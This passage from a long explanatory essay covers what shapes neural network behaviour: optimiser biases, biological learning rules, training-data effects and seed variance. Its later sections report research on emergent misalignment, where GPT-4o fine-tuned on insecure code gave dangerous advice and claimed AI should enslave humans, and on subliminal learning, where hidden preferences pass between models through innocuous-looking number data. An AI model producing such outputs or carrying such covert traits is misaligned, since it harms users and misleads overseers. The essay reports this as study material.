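The second term pushes the weights back and forth, and it averages out because $x$ is positive about as often as negative. The third term contains $x^2$, so it always pushes towards lower curvature. On average, then, the weights move as if they were descending

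$$L + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 S$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the current average of $x^2$. The swings grow until this extra term exactly cancels the tendency of the curvature to rise.

The term in $S$ doesn't appear in the training code. One could call the sum an effective loss, as opposed to the written loss. Doubling $\eta$ changes this effective loss by halving the maximum curvature at which training remains stable. Cohen and colleagues used this method to predict long training runs for several kinds of network with good numerical accuracy. They also found that RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of the slope, moves towards regions of low curvature, where it can take larger steps. Their derivation is informal, assumes that every step uses all the data, and doesn't explain why the curvature tends to rise.

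Some of an optimiser's biases towards particular solutions may not be expressible as a formula. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, cite evidence that an explicit penalty cannot easily reproduce the effect. They argue that researchers should treat the optimiser as a source of inductive bias, as they already treat the architecture, because changing the optimiser changes how errors are attributed to individual weights.

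### Changing only the optimiser

Muon, an optimiser from 2024 that several developers now use for large models, has given researchers a good chance to test this. It treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a sum of patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, with a certain strength. In matrix notation the gradient is $U \Sigma V^\top$, with the strengths in $\Sigma$, and Muon updates the weights by

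$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \, U V^\top$$

Dropping $\Sigma$ makes all the patterns equally strong, so rare or weak ones grow as fast as dominant ones. By contrast, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), gradient descent on small batches, tends to learn the strongest pattern first and then the others in turn. In practice, Muon first averages the gradient over recent steps and computes $UV^\top$ approximately.

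Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that learning everything at once can make a network generalize worse. They trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers, such as 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, which goes up in threes. The training sequences went up by one, two or three, or down by one or three, but never down by two. The transformer trained with SGD learned to count down by two almost as well as it counted up by two, while the one trained with Muon did badly at it.

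In another test, a linear network had to learn the same simple mapping from each of seven kinds of input to each of seven kinds of output, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations. Both SGD and a simplified form of Muon fitted those 14 perfectly, but only the SGD network got the other 35 right. Its shared layer used about four dimensions, as many as the mapping needs.

In a third experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with one lit pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. When the pixel and the digit indicated different labels, the final SGD network mostly followed the digit, while the final Muon network mostly followed the pixel. With a bright enough pixel, Muon became better than SGD at learning to use the digit, because the pixel was then the strongest pattern and SGD learned it first.

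These networks are tiny. Nobody has a reliable way to train large language models with plain SGD, so the practical comparison for large models is between AdamW and Muon. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2 with each. The Muon model reached a slightly lower loss (2.974 against 3.010), and its weight matrices spread their strength over many more directions, with an average "stable rank" of 115 against 66. The AdamW model had sparser internal activity. An experiment on synthetic text suggested that models trained with Muon rely more on rote memorisation.

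Other comparisons favour Muon. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that both optimisers learned common facts well but Muon learned rare ones better. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave both optimisers the same training budget and tuned each separately. The Muon models were better at predicting text with typing errors and adapted better to new datasets. In GPT-2, their internal activity used the equivalent of 16 dimensions per layer, compared with 11 for Adam. Some of this advantage may have arisen because the Muon models learned more from the same budget, not because they learned differently.

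The direction of such effects can also depend on the setting. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a digit dataset in turn, from identical starting weights. Networks trained with Shampoo used *fewer* dimensions than those trained with AdamW or SGD, and forgot less of the earlier tasks. Shampoo is an optimiser whose update reduces to Muon's without its accumulation of past gradients.

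Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, report a large negative result that contrasts with these findings. They trained language models with six optimisers on the same text. The models' weights and internal activity were quite different, but for any two models, the difference in loss was almost the same from one new passage to another. Changing the training text could break this pattern.

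The two-weight example suggests how both sets of findings could be true. Its two solutions give the same outputs on the kind of input they were fitted to, but different outputs on (1, −1). Zhang and colleagues mostly tested text from the same source as the training data, although the pattern held when the source changed moderately. Their main comparison averaged the loss over batches of text, so it might miss differences on rare tokens. The optimiser's clearest effects appear on missing combinations, mismatched cues and corrupted text.

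Results on further training are similarly mixed. Liu and colleagues found that a model forgets less when developers fine-tune it with the optimiser used in pretraining. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) confirmed the effect on forgetting, but the benefit on the new tasks disappeared once the learning rate was tuned for each combination of optimisers. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained with AdamW and Muon ended within 0.012 of each other in loss, with the Muon models in regions of lower curvature. They showed no large difference on judged tasks, but that comparison used only one saved model for each optimiser.

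The written loss is thus only part of what training selects for, and how much the rest matters depends on how far new inputs are from the training data. Researchers needed experiments to find out what Muon favours, although its update fits on one line and Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". Developers were already training large models with Muon while researchers ran those experiments.

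### Could a brain use backpropagation?

Neuroscientists don't know the brain's learning rule. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that backpropagation was unrealistic as a model of the brain, a view that Marblestone and colleagues describe as once widely held. The example with $w_1$ and $w_2$ shows the best-known difficulty. Computing the slope for $w_1$ requires sending the error backwards and multiplying it by $w_2$. Synapses transmit in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that match the first. The errors can also be negative, while a neuron's firing rate can't. And each synapse would have to keep a trace of the original activity until the error arrived, without the error disturbing that activity.

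Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that networks can learn even when the backward weights don't match the forward ones. Their method, called feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. In the example, the update for $w_1$ would use $e B x$ instead of $e w_2 x$, where $B$ is an arbitrary fixed number. The update still has the right sign if $B$ and $w_2$ have the same sign. In larger networks, the forward weights gradually come to resemble the random backward ones, which brings the updates within 90 degrees of the downhill direction. But the method has scaled poorly. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues reported in 2018 that it and several other biologically motivated rules did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

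Another family of models places the error signal in a separate part of the neuron. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have basal dendrites near the cell body and apical dendrites that reach towards the surface of the brain. Much of the feedback from other areas arrives on the apical dendrites. A neuron could therefore receive its input on the basal dendrites and its teaching signal on the apical ones.

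In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Yuhang Song and colleagues (2024) propose that neurons first settle into the activity that would give the right output, and that synapses then change to make that activity more likely next time. They call this prospective configuration. Backpropagation works in the opposite order, with the weights changing first and the activity changing as a result.

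Song and colleagues give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it can't hear the water, but it smells the salmon as usual. Backpropagation would weaken the pathway that the two expectations share, so the bear would also expect less smell. With prospective configuration, the other connections compensate as the network learns, so the bear still expects to smell salmon. Song and colleagues also reproduced several patterns from earlier learning experiments on people and rats. This evidence is indirect, because other rules might reproduce the same patterns and nobody observed the synapses in those experiments.

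### Plasticity and teaching signals in living animals

In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (2025), William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. On the basal dendrites, the synapses that grew stronger tended to be those active when the neuron itself fired, much as Hebb's idea predicts. On the apical dendrites of the same type of cell, strengthening depended on whether neighbouring synapses were active together. When the researchers blocked the neurons from firing, strengthening decreased on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones.

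Even a single neuron seems to have two learning rules, which is a problem for any account in which the brain has only one. This finding doesn't show which objective, if any, the two rules improve together.

Learning in the hippocampus also departs from the textbook rule. Katie Bittner and colleagues showed in 2017 that one prolonged electrical event in a neuron's dendrites can turn the neuron into a place cell for the animal's current location. The event strengthens inputs that were active within a few seconds before or after it, even if they did not help make the cell fire. This window is much better suited to linking a place with what happens there than the tens of milliseconds of classical Hebbian rules.

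Neither experiment shows where a teaching signal comes from or what it contains. In backpropagation, every neuron gets its own error signal, which may call for one neuron to fire more and its neighbour to fire less. The alternative is a single signal broadcast to all neurons, such as a burst of dopamine after an unexpected reward. To tell these apart, an experimenter must know how each neuron affects the outcome, which is unknown in ordinary behaviour.

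Valerio Francioni and colleagues (2023) got round this in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by defining the task themselves. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in the two groups turned the pattern in opposite directions, and the mouse earned a reward by turning it to a target angle. The researchers therefore knew in which direction each neuron's activity ought to change, much as an engineer can read it from the gradient.

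The researchers compared recordings from the cell bodies and the distant apical dendrites of these neurons. The difference between the two signals carried information about reward and error, and its sign depended on which group the neuron belonged to. It also predicted how the neuron's activity would change during learning. When the researchers disrupted the dendritic signals with light, the mice learned less well.

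This is the most direct evidence so far that cortical neurons receive individual teaching signals, and it counts against the idea that they learn only from a broadcast signal. It doesn't distinguish backpropagation from several of the proposed substitutes, which also deliver a separate signal to each neuron. The task was also artificial, in that a handful of neurons controlled the screen directly, and credit assignment is harder for a neuron many synapses away from a muscle.

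### Inferring the rule from activity

Researchers can seldom measure synapses on this scale, so some have asked whether they could identify the learning rule from recordings of activity alone. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Aran Nayebi and colleagues trained many artificial networks with four rules, including Adam and a version of feedback alignment. They then trained classifiers to identify the rule from summary statistics of the weights or the activity. The classifiers could distinguish the rules, even for architectures that were not in their training data. Repeated recordings of a few hundred units seemed to be enough, which is feasible in current experiments.

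However, a classifier can only choose from the rules on its list, and a brain may use none of them. Jacob Portes, Christian Schmid and James Murray (2022) tested a broader distinction in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*. An animal that learns by trial and error, from reward alone, should follow the true gradient on average, but noisily. One that works out its errors using an internal model of how its neurons affect the outcome should deviate from the gradient in a consistent direction, because that model will be imperfect. The researchers could tell from changes in neural activity which kind of learning had occurred in simulated experiments where the mapping from neurons to a cursor was known, as it was for Francioni's mice.

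Yash Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Model Based Inference of Synaptic Plasticity Rules*, fit a learning rule to data instead of choosing one from a list. They write the rule as a flexible formula with unknown coefficients, simulate an animal that learns by it, and adjust the coefficients by gradient descent until the simulation matches the recorded activity or behaviour. When they applied this method to the choices of fruit flies learning which odours brought a reward, they found a rule that included active forgetting and predicted the flies' choices better than earlier models did. The formula can still contain only the quantities that the researchers thought to include, and the fit depends on their having the right circuit. That assumption is reasonable for the fly's well-mapped learning centre but much riskier for the mammalian cortex.

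## Training data, the component the proposal left out

The 2019 proposal has no component for training data. Yet the same training code can produce a network that writes English or one that predicts chess moves, depending only on the data it is given.

Richards and colleagues use the environment to judge the three components rather than counting it as a fourth. No learner does well on every conceivable task, because a bias that helps with some tasks hurts with others. A claim that an architecture or objective is good therefore has to specify the tasks it is good for. For an animal, these are the tasks that matter for its survival, and Richards and colleagues use them to decide which objectives, architectures and learning rules are plausible in a brain. The three components are also what an engineer designs, whereas the world supplies an animal's environment.

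Simon and colleagues instead list data beside the architecture, the task and the learning rule. The disagreement is partly about bookkeeping. The loss is an average over the $n$ training examples,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i)$$

so changing the examples changes the function that training minimises, and one could count the data as part of the objective. But the objective would then no longer fit on one line of code, and much of its appeal as an explanation would be gone. The point about design doesn't carry over to language models either, since their developers choose, filter and mix the training text. It seems better to treat data as a fourth component and ask what it explains.

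### Learning from context or from memory

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. No one designed the next-token loss or the transformer to produce it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that it came from the statistics of the training data.

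The training data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence showed a transformer eight drawings with number labels, then a ninth whose label it had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth drawing's character had already appeared three times among the first eight. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. The remaining sequences contained random characters.

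A network can solve a bursty sequence by copying the label from earlier in the sequence or by remembering it from training. Both methods give the same answer, so the loss on these sequences is the same either way. Chan and colleagues tested for copying with new characters whose arbitrary labels could only be found in the context, and for memory with familiar characters that were missing from the context.

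As the number of bursty sequences in the training data increased, the networks got better at learning from context and worse at remembering labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many rare characters. It also became stronger when a character could have several labels or its drawings varied more, although these changes made the task harder.

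Most of these networks had one ability at the expense of the other. The exception came from skewed frequencies, in which the character of rank $r$ appears with probability

$$p(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

The researchers enlarged the collection to 12,800 characters by rotating and flipping the drawings. If $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common characters make up 29% of all appearances, while the 10,000th appears about once in 100,000. Memorising labels helps a network with the common characters, but it needs the context for the rest. With $\alpha = 1$, the networks did well on common characters in both tests. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues warn, however, that the best value may differ in other training set-ups.

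The data alone was not enough to produce in-context learning. Recurrent networks with the same number of weights never did better than chance at it when trained on the same sequences.

Later work qualified this result by showing that the outcome depends on the length of training as well as on the data. Aaditya Singh and colleagues observed in 2023 that in-context learning can fade as training continues and the network comes to rely on answers stored in its weights, a finding that *Contrast Matters* (2026) reviews. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) confirmed that burstier data push a model away from storing answers in its weights, and that enough burstiness tends to eliminate an early phase of memorisation. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), repetition within a sequence made in-context learning appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across sequences up to twice as soon, at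 some risk of overfitting.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained small GPT-2 models on ordinary web text and measured their induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. They selected passages so that pairs of tokens recurred more or less often, while keeping passage length and batch size fixed. More repetition led to stronger induction heads. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Experiments with artificial text showed that the formation of induction heads depends largely on how often pairs recur and how reliably the second token follows the first. In an article about Ada Lovelace, for example, her full name would recur often, and "Lovelace" would reliably follow "Ada".

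Researchers disagree about how much of in-context learning depends on induction heads, but these experiments show which properties of text make it useful for a model to learn to use repetition.

### Why the months form a circle

Researchers have found that language models represent the twelve months as points on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derived this arrangement from how often months appear near each other in text (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026).

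Their proof concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than transformers. These give each word a list of numbers, learned only from which words occur near which others. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur together. The relevant quantity is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

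which is zero if the two words occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that the embeddings consist of the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that multiplication by the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, and those with large eigenvalues give the largest coordinates.

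Now suppose that $M_{ij}$ for two months depends only on how far apart they are around the year. January and February then have the same value as November and December, or as December and January. Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. If $C(d)$ is the value for months $d$ places apart, then for any whole number $k$

$$\sum_{j} C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12}$$

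We can check this by replacing $j$ with $i - d$ and expanding the cosine. The terms with sines cancel because $C$ is the same $d$ months ahead as $d$ months behind, so the cosine wave is an eigenvector. The same argument shows that the sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue.

For example, let $C$ halve with each month of distance, from 64 for a month with itself to 1 for months half a year apart. Then $\lambda_1$ is about 127, $\lambda_2$ is 63 and $\lambda_3$ is 39. The eigenvector for $k = 0$ gives all months the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the average. The two largest coordinates that remain are the cosine and sine of $30m$ degrees, where $m$ is the month's number, which place the months at equal intervals on a circle. The waves with $k = 2$ complete two cycles a year and add a smaller ripple.

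Real text comes close to this. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) counted months in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia, after separating the month of May from the verb "may". Replacing the value for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart preserved 87% of the variation. In the embeddings, neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart. The paper also extended the theory to other symmetries and correctly predicted how embeddings trained on 371 Bach chorales would arrange the major and minor chords. The fit was looser for stars and planets, for which the data was only 131,000 tokens from four old astronomy books.

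The months still formed a circle in calendar order even after Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences of months with each other. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs near "December" much more often than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not.

The explanation is incomplete for large language models. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes inside them too, but these models also use context in ways the theory doesn't account for. For example, when a prompt made it clear that "May" was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer. The theory doesn't predict this or identify which attention heads use the circle to work out what comes five months after November. But it does predict a shape inside the network from a statistic anyone can count, without examining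 the weights.

### How well anyone knows the data

Simon and colleagues write that researchers can inspect every training sample. Whether this makes the data fully known depends on who inspects it and on what "known" means.

The developer comes closest to knowing all of a model's training data, having the files or at least having had them when training began. But keeping accurate records is harder than it sounds. During reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training text, so no one has a complete record unless the developer saved that text. Records can also be wrong, as happened with PolyPythia, a collection of small open models that vary in starting weights and data order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the models meant to differ only in their starting weights all had the same starting weights, and they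 had to train replacements.

Outsiders usually know much less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was one of the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Under the official template, developers must list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the most heavily used domains. A newspaper could learn from this summary that a developer used its website, but the summary isn't detailed enough for a researcher to count how often the names of two months appear together, let alone repeat the training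 run.

Fully open models allow much more. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models along with the code, the weights and many checkpoints, and EleutherAI did the same for its older Pythia models. Most experiments in this section that depend on pretraining data used such models or ones the researchers trained themselves. Even these records have gaps. Aoyama and colleagues could not use OLMo to study how induction heads form, because its first checkpoint was saved after four billion tokens of training, by which time the heads had probably formed.

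The data is also hard to understand. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 80,000 years to get through the 15 trillion tokens of the model considered earlier. Researchers can search and count such a collection, but Simon and colleagues admit that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Researchers have to guess which statistic matters before counting it, and the circle of months shows that the right one may not be obvious.

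### Tracing outputs to examples

Training-data attribution tries to find the training examples most responsible for something a model does. The simplest approach is to search for matching text, as the Allen Institute's OLMoTrace does by finding passages in OLMo's training data that appear word for word in the model's answer. The model could have learned the phrase from a matching passage, but the match doesn't prove that it did. The search also misses examples that taught the model the same thing in other words.

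Other methods use gradients. If the learning rule takes one step of gradient descent on a training example $z$, the loss on some other text $t$ changes by about

$$\Delta L_t \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_t \cdot \nabla L_z$$

Training on the example lowers the loss on the text if the two gradients point in similar directions, meaning their inner product is positive. Suppose the slopes of the loss with respect to two weights are (3, 1) for the text and (1, −2) for the example. The inner product is 1, so a training step on the example with step size 0.1 lowers the loss on the text by about 0.1. A researcher can add up these contributions over the whole training run, though in practice the sum covers only a few checkpoints.

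This sum describes one particular run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish it from asking what would happen if one changed the data and trained again, and complain that researchers often confuse the two. The results can differ greatly. If a thousand documents state the same fact, each may have contributed to the model's knowledge of it, yet removing any one of them would change nothing. Examples used later in training also tend to have more influence on the finished model.

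The circle of months is hard to explain with any method that returns a list of examples, because the evidence for it is spread over millions of sentences about skiing, harvests and hurricanes. The sentences that seem most relevant could be removed without losing the circle. Attribution is more promising for rare facts and memorised passages. Its answers are also hard to check for large models, because researchers have to train the model again each time they test what would have happened without some of the data.

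### Emergent misalignment

Developers can read all of a small dataset and still fail to predict how training on it will change a model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model's answers then included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

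The controls show that a small difference in the data can determine whether the effect appears. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites the finding that training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The insecure code in that second control had the same flaws as the code in the harmful dataset, so someone who inspected only the code could not have told the two datasets apart.

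Training on data other than code can produce the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect advice in other fields, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. The datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for the effect, cover medicine, law, careers and extreme sports, and the smallest has only 200 examples.

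Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is predictable. For each of 822 prompts that a model could answer in an evil way, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on the prompt and its average activity on the training data. After training, answers to prompts closer to the data tended to be more evil. Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73.

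That figure probably overstates how well the method works, since Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. The method also ranks prompts but doesn't predict how misaligned a model will become overall. Still, they could measure the distances before training. They also found that the same content caused much more misalignment when written as answers to requests for advice than when written as code.

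Li and colleagues could make this prediction only by looking inside the original model. The distance between a prompt about marriage and an insecure web server depends on what the model had already learned, and the training data don't contain it.

### Subliminal learning

A reader can see that something is wrong with the data that produce emergent misalignment, but Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass a preference to another model through data with no visible connection to that preference. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train a copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of these lists and ask it for its favourite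 animal. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment with owls, GPT-4.1 nano named owls 12% of the time before such training and over 60% afterwards.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows more clearly how this is possible. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a version in which a small network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no purpose. The teacher learns to classify digits, and its training ignores the extra outputs. These change anyway, because they share the network's earlier layers. The student begins with the teacher's starting weights and learns only to reproduce the three extra outputs on images of random noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that the student never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's outputs for the digits. Cloud and colleagues found that such a student could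 still classify more than half of the test digits correctly, when guessing would give 10%.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that explains this in a simplified case. Suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, its outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the slope of every output with respect to every weight. A student with the same starting weights takes a step of gradient descent to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs. Its weights change by

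$$\Delta_S = \epsilon J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \epsilon\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. The student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the input is. If the teacher's change came from a step that lowered its loss on digits, the student's step can't raise that loss, and will usually lower it slightly. This guarantee requires the same starting weights. With different ones, the student's slopes are different, and most of the gap between the two sets of outputs has nothing to do with digits.

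Some experiments support the claim that the starting weights are essential. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that such transfer is impossible. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested OLMo and Qwen models by training each on numbers the other had generated. After training on numbers from an OLMo model that favoured cats, Qwen named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0%.

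Tang and colleagues ran many more combinations with small models and found weaker transfer even between unrelated ones. They compared students of biased teachers with control students of unbiased ones:

| What teacher and student share | Pythia: students above every control | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: students above every control | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
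| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

The rise is the increase in the probability that a student names its teacher's animal, counting only students that beat every control. "Data" means the order of the training text for Pythia and the collection of text for OLMo. Shared starting weights clearly helped in Pythia but made little difference by themselves in OLMo. Transfer was by far the strongest when the teacher and student were identical models. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

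Nief and colleagues think the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a method of further training that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a square matrix with a million weights, a LoRA of rank 8 learns 16,000 values. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia while training all the weights with plain gradient descent, so LoRA can't be necessary.

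It is still unclear what in the numbers carries the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced them with random numbers drawn to match the frequencies in the teacher's answers. The random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that in larger models, most of the transfer depends on the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. A researcher could therefore find the signal by counting how often each number appears, but would have no reason to connect it with an animal unless they also had the model.

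### Records of a child's or an animal's experience

Neuroscientists have no record of a person's experience as complete as the text files used to train OLMo. Deb Roy, a researcher at MIT, probably made the most complete record of a childhood, using cameras and microphones in his house to record about 90,000 hours of video during his son's first three years. Ceiling cameras don't show what the child was looking at. Head-mounted cameras do, but they have recorded much less of a child's time. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child's head camera, about 1% of the child's waking hours between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word, the network chose the right picture out of four 62% of the time. This shows that the recording contained enough information to learn some words, but not that the child learned them in the same way.

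By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while a large language model may train on more than 100,000 times as many. The child also sees, touches and chooses what to attend to, so its own behaviour partly determines its data. Chan and colleagues wonder whether the skewed statistics of infants' experience help infants become fast learners, as skewed training data did for the transformers. Researchers can't ethically test this by changing what infants experience.

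Experimenters have more control over animals. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens that saw only vertical or only horizontal stripes, and reported that neurons in the visual cortex came to prefer the orientation the kitten had seen. Later experiments found a smaller effect. Like Chan, Blakemore and Cooper changed the data and examined what the learner became, but they controlled only one feature of the animal's experience.

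Even a perfect recording of an experience would leave out the state of the brain that had it. An artificial network's state also affects what it learns. Tang and colleagues trained different checkpoints of the same network on the same teacher's numbers, and late checkpoints acquired the preference much more strongly than early ones.

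## What the same training leaves undetermined

A complete training recipe, including the random seed, determines every weight of the finished network, but knowing the seed doesn't help anyone understand the result. It is more useful to know what the rest of the recipe determines, which researchers can find out by training many copies of a network that differ only in their seeds. The properties that all the copies share come from the objective, architecture, learning rule and data, while the differences between them are due to chance.

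In the two-weight example, the starting point determined which of infinitely many solutions gradient descent reached. Large networks have much more of this freedom, and some of it is trivial. For example, the 12 attention heads in one layer of the smallest GPT-2 can be arranged in about 479 million orders without changing any output. Other differences between copies trained the same way do change what the network does.

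### Equal scores, different rules

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and in the order of the training examples. On the standard test they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

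A network can do well on that test with a shortcut, which is to say that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. The researchers therefore also used a test with many sentence pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
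| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would give 50%. Every copy failed on the passive sentences in the last row, so that failure follows from the shared recipe and pretrained weights. The recipe did not determine the results on the other two types. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues later found that copies using grammar and copies using the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss. A path with low loss joins the weights of two copies in the same group, but not of two copies from different groups.

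The small spread in scores on the standard test may overstate how much the networks differ. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Its average accuracy on 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and the best runs got above 95%. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other.

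Each image behaved almost like a separate coin toss. If a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of the runs gets image $i$ wrong, and errors on different images are independent, then accuracy on $n$ images varies between runs with a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\,(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, close to the measured 0.149. Equally good networks can therefore fail on different images. Jordan found little real variation in quality for the version of BERT that McCoy and colleagues used, but a lot for a larger version that is unstable when trained further. Quality also varied when the test images came from a different source than the training set. Chance, like the optimiser, seems to matter much more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

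### Outcomes in clusters

Whether a network learns some skills at all depends partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using 80 random seeds for each setting. An English speaker turns "The dog that can bark has slept" into "Has the dog that can bark slept?" by moving the main auxiliary verb. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that bark has slept?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences contained hints about which was right.

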